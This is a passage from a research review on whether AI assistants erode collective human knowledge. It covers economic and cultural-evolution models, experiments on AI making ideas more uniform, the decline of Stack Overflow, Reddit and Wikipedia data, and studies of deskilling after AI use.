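The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that issued the paper, says that a two-phase policy is generally necessary, but the paper itself says that the first phase is unnecessary if the stock of general knowledge is already high enough. In the example, the tipping point under an 80% cap is only 1%, so the cap alone would work unless general knowledge had almost disappeared.

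Both phases make people worse off at first. If regulators capped the 90% AI at 80% when it arrived, the average payoff in the first period would be 0.76 instead of 0.83. If they waited until the fifth period and then suppressed the advice, the average payoff would drop from 0.64 to 0.49, because people would have neither the AI nor much general knowledge. It would recover to 0.63 one period later, but a period in this model is a whole cohort of decision-makers. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies only by the average payoff over an infinite future, so losses in any finite transition don't affect their assessment, even though those losses could include worse diagnoses for patients during the suppression.

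Limiting the accuracy of AI advice also faces practical obstacles. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that developers have no reason to degrade their own products, and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it, since accuracy has many dimensions. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, because several professions already restrict how practitioners give advice. They prefer to strengthen the pooling of validated human knowledge, which a country can do on its own.

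Pooling seems the better of the two remedies, though its effect on the collapse threshold is modest. In the example, pooling the findings of ten times as many people raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable from about 89% to 93%. The model also treats pooling as flawless. Acemoglu and colleagues, studying AI that averages opinions, found that one global AI can pool knowledge worse than several local ones, so the benefit depends on which systems do the pooling and how.

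### Why this model predicts a loss and Rogers' does not

In Rogers' model and the basic simulations of Collins and colleagues, anyone can go back to learning alone and do as well as before, so the average doesn't settle below that level. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a person can't regain her old payoff by giving up the AI on her own. A doctor who ignores the AI and examines every patient thoroughly still depends on medical knowledge that thousands of others used to renew. In the fifth period of the example, a person who gave up the AI would get at most 0.49, compared with the 0.66 she would have had before it arrived, and she would still do better by using it.

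Baumann and colleagues also find a loss, but for a different reason: part of the harm from worse AI work falls on the user's partner. The loss in average payoff equals the share of people using AI times the effort each of them saves. For example, when half the population uses AI and each user saves 0.5, an average payoff of 2.5 falls to 2.25.

They conclude that society would be better off without AI for any job that some people still do themselves. Their equations support only a weaker claim. Half the population chooses to use AI in this case, but if only an eighth did, the average payoff would be about 2.53, slightly above the level without AI. As in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, a little AI use helps, but people use too much when they choose for themselves.

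Baumann and colleagues find no such loss for tasks that people would otherwise leave undone, such as transcribing meetings. AI always raises the average payoff for these tasks, even if its quality declines with use. For tasks people would do anyway, if AI stays good enough to replace human effort entirely, it raises the average payoff only when the effort saved exceeds the loss of quality.

People who use AI for one kind of task may use it for another out of habit. In one example from Baumann and colleagues, people divide their time between routine work, where AI helps, and creative work, where it does harm, and they have to use the same approach for both. If they do only creative work, AI lowers the average payoff by 0.12. If 56% of their time goes to routine work, the loss reaches 0.75, because the routine work leads everyone to use AI for the creative work too. Above about 63%, AI becomes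 beneficial, since without it people would do no work of either kind. A complete inability to switch is extreme, but a milder version of the effect occurs when switching is merely inconvenient.

### Objections to the model

The complete collapse results from the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own. If it had any value, people would make some effort even with no general knowledge left, and that effort would start to rebuild it. None of the extensions in the paper relaxes this assumption. Even if it were relaxed, near-perfect advice in the example would still leave people worse off than no AI unless context-specific knowledge alone was worth about 70% of a fully right decision.

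People might benefit from some kinds of advice without understanding why it works. A patient who receives the right prescription, for example, doesn't need to understand bacteria. The AI needs that understanding instead, but the model doesn't cover where it comes from, because the accuracy of the advice stays fixed however little general knowledge remains. Kallel and El Louadi describe declining AI accuracy as the model's most distinctive prediction. Such a decline is a reasonable worry, but predicting it requires an assumption that the equations don't contain.

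Kallel and El Louadi mainly object that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI. They expect large differences between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and many people investigate things out of curiosity. The two propose tracking how much people contribute to shared repositories and documentation as AI assistants reach different teams or firms at different times. However, they define elasticity by how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to its reward, so we couldn't use an estimate of the first for the second.

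If norms and curiosity only make people less responsive to incentives, the tipping point may disappear, but extremely accurate advice still erodes general knowledge and eventually lowers the payoff. If they guarantee a minimum of effort however capable the AI is, such advice can raise the payoff instead. If everyone in the example kept up a tenth of their former effort out of duty, the average payoff with near-perfect advice would be about 0.74, above both the 0.66 without AI and the earlier peak of 0.71. Even a twentieth would be enough to avoid a loss. These figures depend on the invented values, but they suggest that a small amount of dependable effort is worth much more than a large amount that disappears when AI improves.

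Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that such effort already exists and that the model leaves it out by assuming that people are identical and that each generation lives for only one period. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied how women past childbearing age help their descendants survive. These women make up about a third of adult women in every human population studied. Robbins compares them to senior practitioners, who benefit from their apprentices' success and their own reputation, and so still have a reason to work when AI advice is available. If they keep adding to general knowledge while novices stop, that knowledge can't collapse completely.

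The mathematics is right, but the contribution has to be new knowledge about current conditions. In the model, the community keeps a perfect record of past findings, and general knowledge declines because the world changes. A retired doctor therefore adds nothing by passing on what she learned thirty years ago; she has to keep finding out how diseases behave now. Today's novices will also be the senior practitioners in thirty years, and they may have less to contribute if they relied on AI throughout their training. The contributions Robbins describes could therefore delay the loss by a generation without preventing it, unless somebody makes sure that new experts keep developing.

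In the base model, the AI discovers nothing, although systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already add to general knowledge. A steady supply of discoveries made without human effort prevents complete collapse for the same reason that dutiful effort does, and a large enough supply would remove the loss.

AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a difficult case into a publishable report. Kallel and El Louadi argue that this might outweigh the fall in effort. But to keep general knowledge at its old level in the example, each unit of effort would have to yield about 2.4 times as much public information when the AI is right 80% of the time, and 7.5 times as much at 88%. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a related case in which more accurate AI also pools knowledge better. They find that general knowledge still vanishes as the advice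 approaches perfection, unless pooling improves exponentially fast with accuracy. Because this result concerns the limit, it doesn't establish whether better pooling would make up for the reduced effort at the accuracy of any actual system.

Finally, people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find. The model includes only one task, so any effort moved elsewhere is lost. If enough of that effort went into other public work, general knowledge could grow even as people stopped working out routine cases themselves. Kallel and El Louadi say that systematic evidence of this would refute the central mechanism.

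## Variety of ideas and cumulative progress

In Rogers' model an answer is either right or wrong, so a copier can at best match the person she copies. But much human knowledge, such as how to prepare the fern nardoo, improves over generations as people add to it, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. This progress depends on how much people's attempts differ as well as how many people make them, because people can copy a better version only after someone has produced one that differs from the rest.

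### How imperfect copies can produce progress

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, described this process with a simple model. In each generation, N people try to copy whoever is best at some skill, such as making arrows. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. Two numbers describe the copies. The shortfall is how far a typical copy falls below the teacher's skill, and the spread is how much the copies vary. Average skill then changes in each generation by

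−shortfall + spread × (0.58 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, about 6.9 for 1,000 people. A larger spread speeds up progress because it makes the best copy better, even though it also makes the worst copies worse.

If the shortfall is 8 and the spread is 1, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the teacher. Average skill then rises by about 0.9 per generation among 4,000 learners but falls by 0.5 among 1,000. Maintaining the skill takes roughly 1,700 learners. Maintaining an easier skill, with a shortfall of 5, takes only 83, so a population of 1,000 can improve its simple tools while losing its complex ones.

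Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished from the record, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some practices because they didn't suit the climate. Henrich answers that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate, kept their bone tools, nets and sewn clothing. This is a good reply to the climate explanation, but it doesn't confirm the formula. *Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners.

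Luck is also a poor explanation for much innovation. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, had 1,243 people combine items to make new tools, either alone or in groups whose members could copy each other. Some saw familiar objects, such as a stone and a branch, while others saw abstract symbols that combined according to the same rules. Those who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could copy. Useful variety therefore seems to come largely from people who know something about what they are combining, rather than from random variation.

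### Why the paradox returns

Ehn and Laland extended Rogers' model to solutions that people can refine step by step. In one of their examples, a person working alone has an 85% chance of achieving each further step and reaches between five and six steps on average. A copier has a 99% chance of reproducing each step of someone else's solution. Copying errors can only lose steps in this model, so every improvement comes from individual learning. As in Rogers' original model, individuals who only copied spread until they did no better than individual learners, so accumulation doesn't remove the paradox by itself.

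Critical social learning, which usually solves the paradox for a single answer, is less reliable here because a learner has to decide when a copied solution is good enough. If every step is worth as much as the last, a learner should never be satisfied. Critical learners are then replaced by what Ehn and Laland call individual refiners, who copy first and always try to improve the copy.

If each further step adds less than the one before, critical learning can evolve, but it raises the average payoff only if people set a high enough standard. In one example, a population that settled for a single step did not escape the paradox. Individuals did best by stopping at three steps, but the group did best when everybody aimed for six, because others could copy the extra refinements. The learning externality therefore also applies to improving an answer that already works.

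Conditional social learners, who try alone first, escape the paradox, but they can't build on earlier work because they start from nothing each time. Refiners accumulated the most knowledge. But when later steps were worth less, critical and conditional learners had higher payoffs, so selection wouldn't favour refiners.

A programmer who accepts the first fix that runs stops after one step. She would be a refiner if she started from the assistant's program and used the hour she saved to make it faster or simpler.

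### AI as a complement or a substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to Henrich's model. A person writing an essay uses AI as a complement if she asks it for suggestions but writes the essay herself, and as a substitute if she has it write most of the essay. Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses reduce the spread, and that both reduce the shortfall because AI helps people come closer to the best existing work. In their main comparison, complement use cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, whereas substitute use cuts both by half.

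Each simulated population had 1,000 people, 10% of whom used AI at the start. People tended to adopt the AI habits of those with more skill. Populations with substitute users were ahead at first, but those with complement users overtook them after 18 generations and stayed ahead.

Applying Henrich's formula to the paper's starting values (a shortfall of 1 and a spread of 0.5) shows why:

| Use of AI | Average skill compared with the teacher's | Progress per generation if everybody does this |
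|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Substitution spreads within one population because everybody learns from the same best teacher, and substitution is the habit that brings people closest to that teacher. It makes later teachers improve more slowly, but this holds back everyone equally, including those who still do their own work. In a well-mixed population, substitution displaced the other two habits under all the learning parameters that Zhong and colleagues tried.

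The 18 generations are rounds of copying, which could be much shorter than human generations. The number is probably this high because so few people used AI at the start. Under the formula, if everyone had used it from the first round, complement users would be ahead by the second.

Competition between groups can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided the population into three groups, one without AI, one with early adopters who used AI as a complement, and one with early adopters who used it as a substitute. People picked up AI habits mostly from their own group. The group with complement users eventually produced better teachers and pulled ahead, and people in other groups copied its habits. In repeated runs, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of contacts were within groups. With more mixing, substitution spread into the successful group before its advantage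 could build up. This condition is hard to meet, since people also learn how to use AI from strangers online.

The case against substitution also depends on how much variety it removes for each error it prevents. In the example above, substitution slows progress if each further 10% cut in the shortfall also cuts the spread by more than about 2.7%. For the difficult arrow-making skill in a population of 1,000, the limit is 10.7%. In that case, using AI as a complement would turn a loss of 0.5 per generation into a gain of 0.7, and even substitution would halve the rate of loss. AI that copies accurately could therefore preserve skills that too few people practise.

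Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have cited Henrich's model far more often than they have tested it, and that they chose the effects of AI in their own model. Their model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up people's rounds of learning. Its main assumption, that AI makes people's results more alike, is easier to test.

### When AI supplies the ideas

An influential 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but resembled each other more, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). The same paper describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. However, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most such studies compare human writing with writing by AI alone, which doesn't show what happens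 when people write with AI's help.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared ways of using AI by asking 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then saw AI suggestions for explaining them.

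To measure variety, Dong and Yakura used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and calculated how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group. Higher figures mean less variety:

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

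Ideas became clearly less varied only when AI supplied them. AI help with explanations left the ideas about as varied as before but made their wording more alike. Without AI, non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers, but this difference almost vanished when both groups started from AI suggestions.

AI-supplied metaphors also got better ratings from 351 readers who didn't know how people had produced them. Native speakers gained on novelty, surprise and aptness, while non-native speakers gained only on aptness. Writers therefore have a private reason to use AI in the way that makes the whole collection less varied, as in the model of Zhong and colleagues.

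The ratings support the other half of that model less well. Progress in Henrich's sense depends on the quality of the best attempts, and a collection can become more uniform without its best items getting worse. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest work but not the best. That fits the results for non-native speakers, whose ratings for novelty and surprise rose only among the weakest metaphors. For native speakers, these ratings rose by 7.5 points out of 100 at the 10th percentile and by 4.5 at the 90th, so good metaphors also improved, but by less.

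This pattern looks more like complement use than substitution in the model. Zhong and colleagues' values for complement use imply a gain at the 90th percentile about two thirds as large as at the 10th, close to what the native speakers achieved. Their values for substitution imply a slight drop at the 90th percentile. One short writing task can't settle the question, because it doesn't show what later writers could have built on the metaphors that nobody wrote. But it suggests that halving the spread may be too pessimistic, even for people who start from AI ideas.

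AI may have helped with variety in one case. Non-native speakers in the two AI groups could work in their own language and have the AI translate the result. Among AI-assisted non-native writers, only those who did this and otherwise used AI just for explanations got higher ratings without a loss of variety. There were only about 40 of them, and they had chosen the language themselves, so the result is tentative and needs further research.

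### How alike the answers of AI systems are

If AI systems had different habits, people could preserve variety by using different ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) by giving more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. On a similar measure of meaning, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

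In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same request will always look fairly similar, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Ordinary pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original figures suggest.

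They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. This may not mean that the models are less imaginative than people, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

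Dong and Yakura's experiment makes such a comparison for another set of metaphors. It ended a session if a writer repeatedly switched to another window. They had three AI models imitate each human writer, using details such as age, education and native language. Every AI collection was less varied than every human one, including the human collection based on AI ideas. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the variety of people working without AI. This makes it more likely that the convergence is real and doesn't merely reflect human habits.

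More randomness doesn't solve the problem. When Dong and Yakura set GPT-4o mini's randomness to its maximum, its metaphors became more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish. Better instructions help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas hardly changed.

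People can thus still get unusual ideas by asking for them, but someone who asks once and accepts the answer will probably get the river. Peterson raised a broader version of this worry in 2024, arguing that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. He meant the loss of less common knowledge and perspectives, whereas the model of Acemoglu and colleagues concerns the loss of general knowledge. In Peterson's sense, a fact can remain in every library and still drop out of use because asking an AI is easier than looking it up, and model collapse makes this more likely.

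### Narrower topics in science

Researchers have also looked for a narrowing of ideas outside laboratory experiments. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. In equally large samples, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers without AI. Studies citing the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than studies citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that AI papers less often start a new line of research that others develop together.

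The most likely reason is that AI methods need data. Hao and colleagues found that fields with plentiful data attracted AI research disproportionately, while a topic's original impact and funding priority made little difference. Scientists also have strong incentives to work where data is plentiful, since those who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't. Some of that difference may reflect which scientists take up AI.

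The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion about science as a whole than these figures support. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and their narrower range of topics reduces the range across science only if they replace work on other topics. The software may also rate papers that share a method as similar because their summaries use the same technical terms. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning for analysing data rather than chatbots that suggest what to study, for which the evidence is still preliminary.

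### When people and AI search together

Most of these experiments stop after one round, but cumulative progress requires people to build on each other's results. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players look for a hidden word, such as "compass", and score points for guesses with a similar meaning. Each player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player, for ten rounds. Some chains consisted only of people, some only of the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of a random mixture of both.

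The mixed chains did best, with an average top score of 87.8 per round, compared with 65.3 for the AI alone. They led the all-human chains for most of the game, but the all-human chains caught up in the last two rounds, so the AI mainly made the search faster. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the AI-only score to just 72.8. Different AI models therefore added some useful variety to each other's search, but less than people did.

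The AI stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess had scored badly. People moved away from poor guesses and towards good ones. In a mixed chain, a person's unexpected guess could take the AI to a more promising area, which it then searched thoroughly. Giving the AI the full history of guesses or a higher randomness setting did not produce the same improvement.

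People who played all ten rounds alone made the most varied guesses but scored lower than people who could build on each other's guesses. In the solo games, 86% of guesses were different words, compared with 58% in the mixed chains and 37% in the AI chains. AI reduced the variety of guesses in the mixed chains but made better use of the guesses that remained.

The models in this game are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may search more widely. A more lasting limitation is that Li and colleagues reserved about half the rounds in the mixed chains for people, which nobody does in ordinary work. A person who handed her round to the AI would save effort, but the group would lose the human guesses that had been moving the AI away from poor answers.

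## Evidence on human inquiry and contribution since AI assistants spread

In the models, a population needs some people to keep finding things out, and easy copying can leave too few of them. Evidence that this has happened since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 could take three forms: people publishing less of what they find, their publications containing less that is new, or people becoming less able to work things out without AI.

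A decline in activity on a site doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, since the decline may have started earlier or have another cause. The better studies therefore compare it with the change over the same months on sites where people had less use for AI. This comparison works only if activity on both kinds of site would have changed in the same way without AI.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

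del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which the first ChatGPT was bad at. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, most of whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over six months, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway.

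These figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by about 10%, so answers must have fallen by more. The difference matters because an answer may contain a discovery, while a question usually shows only that somebody is stuck. Newcomers posted 8% less than expected from the comparison sites, people with up to 100 earlier posts about 22% less, and those with more than 100 about 15% less. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a similar overall decline but a sharp drop among newcomers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues do not resolve this disagreement.

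The decline then accelerated. The table combines yearly totals from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) with the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools, from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 | – |
| 2020 | 1,855,000 | – |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | – |
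| 2023 | 789,000 | 44% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 62% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 79% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,000 | – |

Questions on the site were already falling by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT. At that rate, the site would have received roughly 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. The earlier trend therefore explains only a small part of the later decline.

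*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) nevertheless says that AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause. One of its arguments is weak because it places the company's October 2023 layoffs before the AI trend, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. The closure of Yahoo Answers in 2021 is better evidence that such sites had other problems.

AI's share of the losses since 2023 is hard to measure. Once some users leave, the rest get less help and less recognition, so more of them leave, including people who rarely use AI. The Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites used for comparison are also no longer a good baseline, because good AI models have become available in Russia and China and have improved greatly at mathematics. For this reason, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison beyond May 2023.

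### Routine and novel questions

The loss of human questions would matter little if only routine ones had moved to AI, and data from the first months after ChatGPT's release fit that pattern. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. After the release, questions with existing label combinations fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

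That increase can't have lasted. If 1,700 questions were 3.9% of the earlier number, people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month. In 2025, the site received about 9,000 questions a month in total, so even if all of them were novel, the number of novel questions had fallen by roughly four fifths. The measure is crude, since an unusual set of labels can describe a routine problem, but it agrees with the earlier estimate that the site also lost most of its advanced Python questions.

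That estimate uses difficulty ratings from Han and colleagues, who also measured the complexity of the code people posted. After three years, complexity across 13 programming languages was only 4.9% above the earlier trend. The remaining questions are harder on average, but the change appears much smaller by this measure than by the ratings.

The people who answer questions have also changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by their main activity in the year before ChatGPT, then followed them for a year. Those who had mostly asked questions asked less and answered more, but their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and the people asking accepted a smaller share of them. Some of these users were probably posting what a chatbot had told them, which adds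 no new discoveries.

Habitual answerers wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. The habitual answerers also asked as many questions as before, increasingly about new and fast-growing topics. So in the first year, some of the most knowledgeable users were still bringing unfamiliar problems to the site. The study ends in November 2023, before most of the collapse.

### Why Reddit looks different

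The same early decline did not occur on the discussion site Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities. They compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

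Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release. But the earlier comparisons showed that these communities had been shrinking at that rate for years, so the fall is not evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

The number of posts may have held steady only because AI was writing more of them. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,000 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025. The share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones, probably too little to hide the 8% decline that an earlier Reddit study had reported. The share of AI-written replies rose no more in informational communities than in hobby ones, although the software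 often failed to recognise replies by newer models.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this kind could have produced every published estimate, including the 25% for Stack Overflow. This is a serious objection to studies that compare a site only with its own past, but it is less convincing for Stack Overflow. Their tests cover only Reddit, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got similar results after allowing each site its own earlier trend. Stack Overflow's losses since then are also far larger than any drift Ibrahim and Zaki measured.

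The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. A later comparison, covering 2024 and 2025, found a 24% rise in informational posts, but Google had meanwhile made a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how its search results present answers. The rise is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect, though it makes a large hidden decline unlikely.

Programming may suit AI unusually well because suggested fixes are easy to check. Someone in a lease dispute can't test an answer as easily and may want to hear from people who have been through the same thing.

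### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's losses so far are mainly among readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier (Computing, *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*). The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, cites an outside estimate that visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, though its writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason.

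Human readers are difficult to count because some bots imitate people to avoid detection. Pew Research Center reports more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025, and an average of about 185 billion human views a year over the past decade, but the number of human readers may be lower than these figures suggest.

Comparisons between articles give better evidence that AI plays a part. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that articles resembling what ChatGPT writes on the same subject lost views relative to other articles. They may also have received fewer edits, especially if they were new, but that result was inconclusive.

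*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia in six languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available with Wikipedia in six spoken mainly where it wasn't. Page views may have grown less in the first group, but the study found no evidence that ChatGPT affected edits or the number of editors.

This difference from Stack Overflow makes sense because Wikipedia editors can improve an article without anyone requesting it, whereas answers on Stack Overflow stop when people stop asking questions. However, editors start out as readers, and the Wikimedia Foundation worries that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. A loss of editors could take years to appear, so the early studies of editing can't rule it out.

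Wikipedia editing is an imperfect measure of exploration because Wikipedia forbids original research, so its editors collect what others have already published. Active editing shows that people still organise and check knowledge, which is valuable, but not that they are discovering more of it.

### More code and less discussion

Perhaps those who still contribute now contribute more. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a site where people publish and jointly develop software, from 2019 to 2025. After mid-2022, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became generally available, they produced more code but took less part in public discussion:

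| Average per person and quarter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 89.3 | 118.7 |
| Proposed changes that a project accepted | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| Reviews of other people's code | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Comments on other people's projects | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Different people they interacted with | 7.4 | 5.6 |

Before AI assistants, a programmer who produced more than usual in a quarter also tended to take part in more public discussion. That link weakened by about 44%. It weakened most for comments that asked questions and for requests for help with faults, which an assistant can most easily replace. Of 237 programmers who answered a survey, 58% said that they asked other developers for help less often since adopting AI. (Only 8.6% of those invited took part.)

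The extra code is a public contribution, and later models can learn from it. But an assistant may have written much of it, and finished code rarely records which attempts failed or why, so a one-third increase in saved changes doesn't imply an equal increase in discoveries. The fall in discussion also has other possible explanations. Jiang considers the most serious to be changes to GitHub, which added AI chat and moved some questions to a separate forum that the study didn't count. The link weakened only about half as much among programmers employed by companies, perhaps because their employers require them to review each other's work.

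### Discoveries inside private conversations

Suppose the programmer tells her assistant that its fix failed, then reports that changing one setting solved the problem. The conversation now contains the symptom, the wrong fix and the right one, much like a good Stack Overflow thread. If the company trains its next model on the conversation, her exploration may help other people get the right answer from that model, even though she published nothing.

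The company now has the knowledge, and other people can get it only through the company's model. They can't see when she made the discovery, whether anyone disputed it, or that it came from her. Competitors can't train on it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this a shift from public to private knowledge, and expect it to favour whichever company is already ahead, because more users supply more reports, which improve the model, and a better model attracts more users.

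Splitting discoveries among AI companies also makes people repeat each other's work. In a hypothetical market of four companies with equally many users, all four can learn from a solution that someone posts publicly. If people instead tell only their own assistant, a given company has a 25% chance of receiving the solution after one person finds it, and still only a 76% chance after five people find it independently.

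Users never tell the AI assistant about many of their discoveries. A programmer who gets her program working has no reason to go back and explain what was wrong. If she closes the window without replying, the company that runs the assistant can't tell whether the last suggestion worked or she gave up. Coding agents that run the program themselves can record whether the fault went away, so their records are probably more informative than ordinary chats.

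The number of public posts is therefore a misleading measure of the supply of new data. A company with hundreds of millions of users may receive more reports of new problems than Stack Overflow ever did, while a new competitor or a university has far fewer to learn from than it would have had in 2022. Outsiders can't check how many of those reports the companies use, or how many contain anything new.

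### What people can do without AI

People can bring a discovery to a conversation only if they can still make one. In one version of their simulation, Collins and colleagues assumed that each use of AI weakens a person's ability to learn alone. Experiments on a related question have tested how well people perform without AI after practising with it.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The chat raised grades during practice by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In an exam without help, students who had used the chat scored 17% lower than the book group. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group, so withholding answers prevented the harm, but the large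 gains during practice did not carry over to the exam.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard study one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught interactive class. The tutor led them through problems step by step. Tests taken soon afterwards showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and they did so in less time. In Rogers' model, a tutor like this would lower c and so raise the average payoff.

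Results for programming resemble those for the ordinary chat. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster statistically, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

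All three experiments concern people learning something new, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined a skill that doctors already had. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI in other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the drop.

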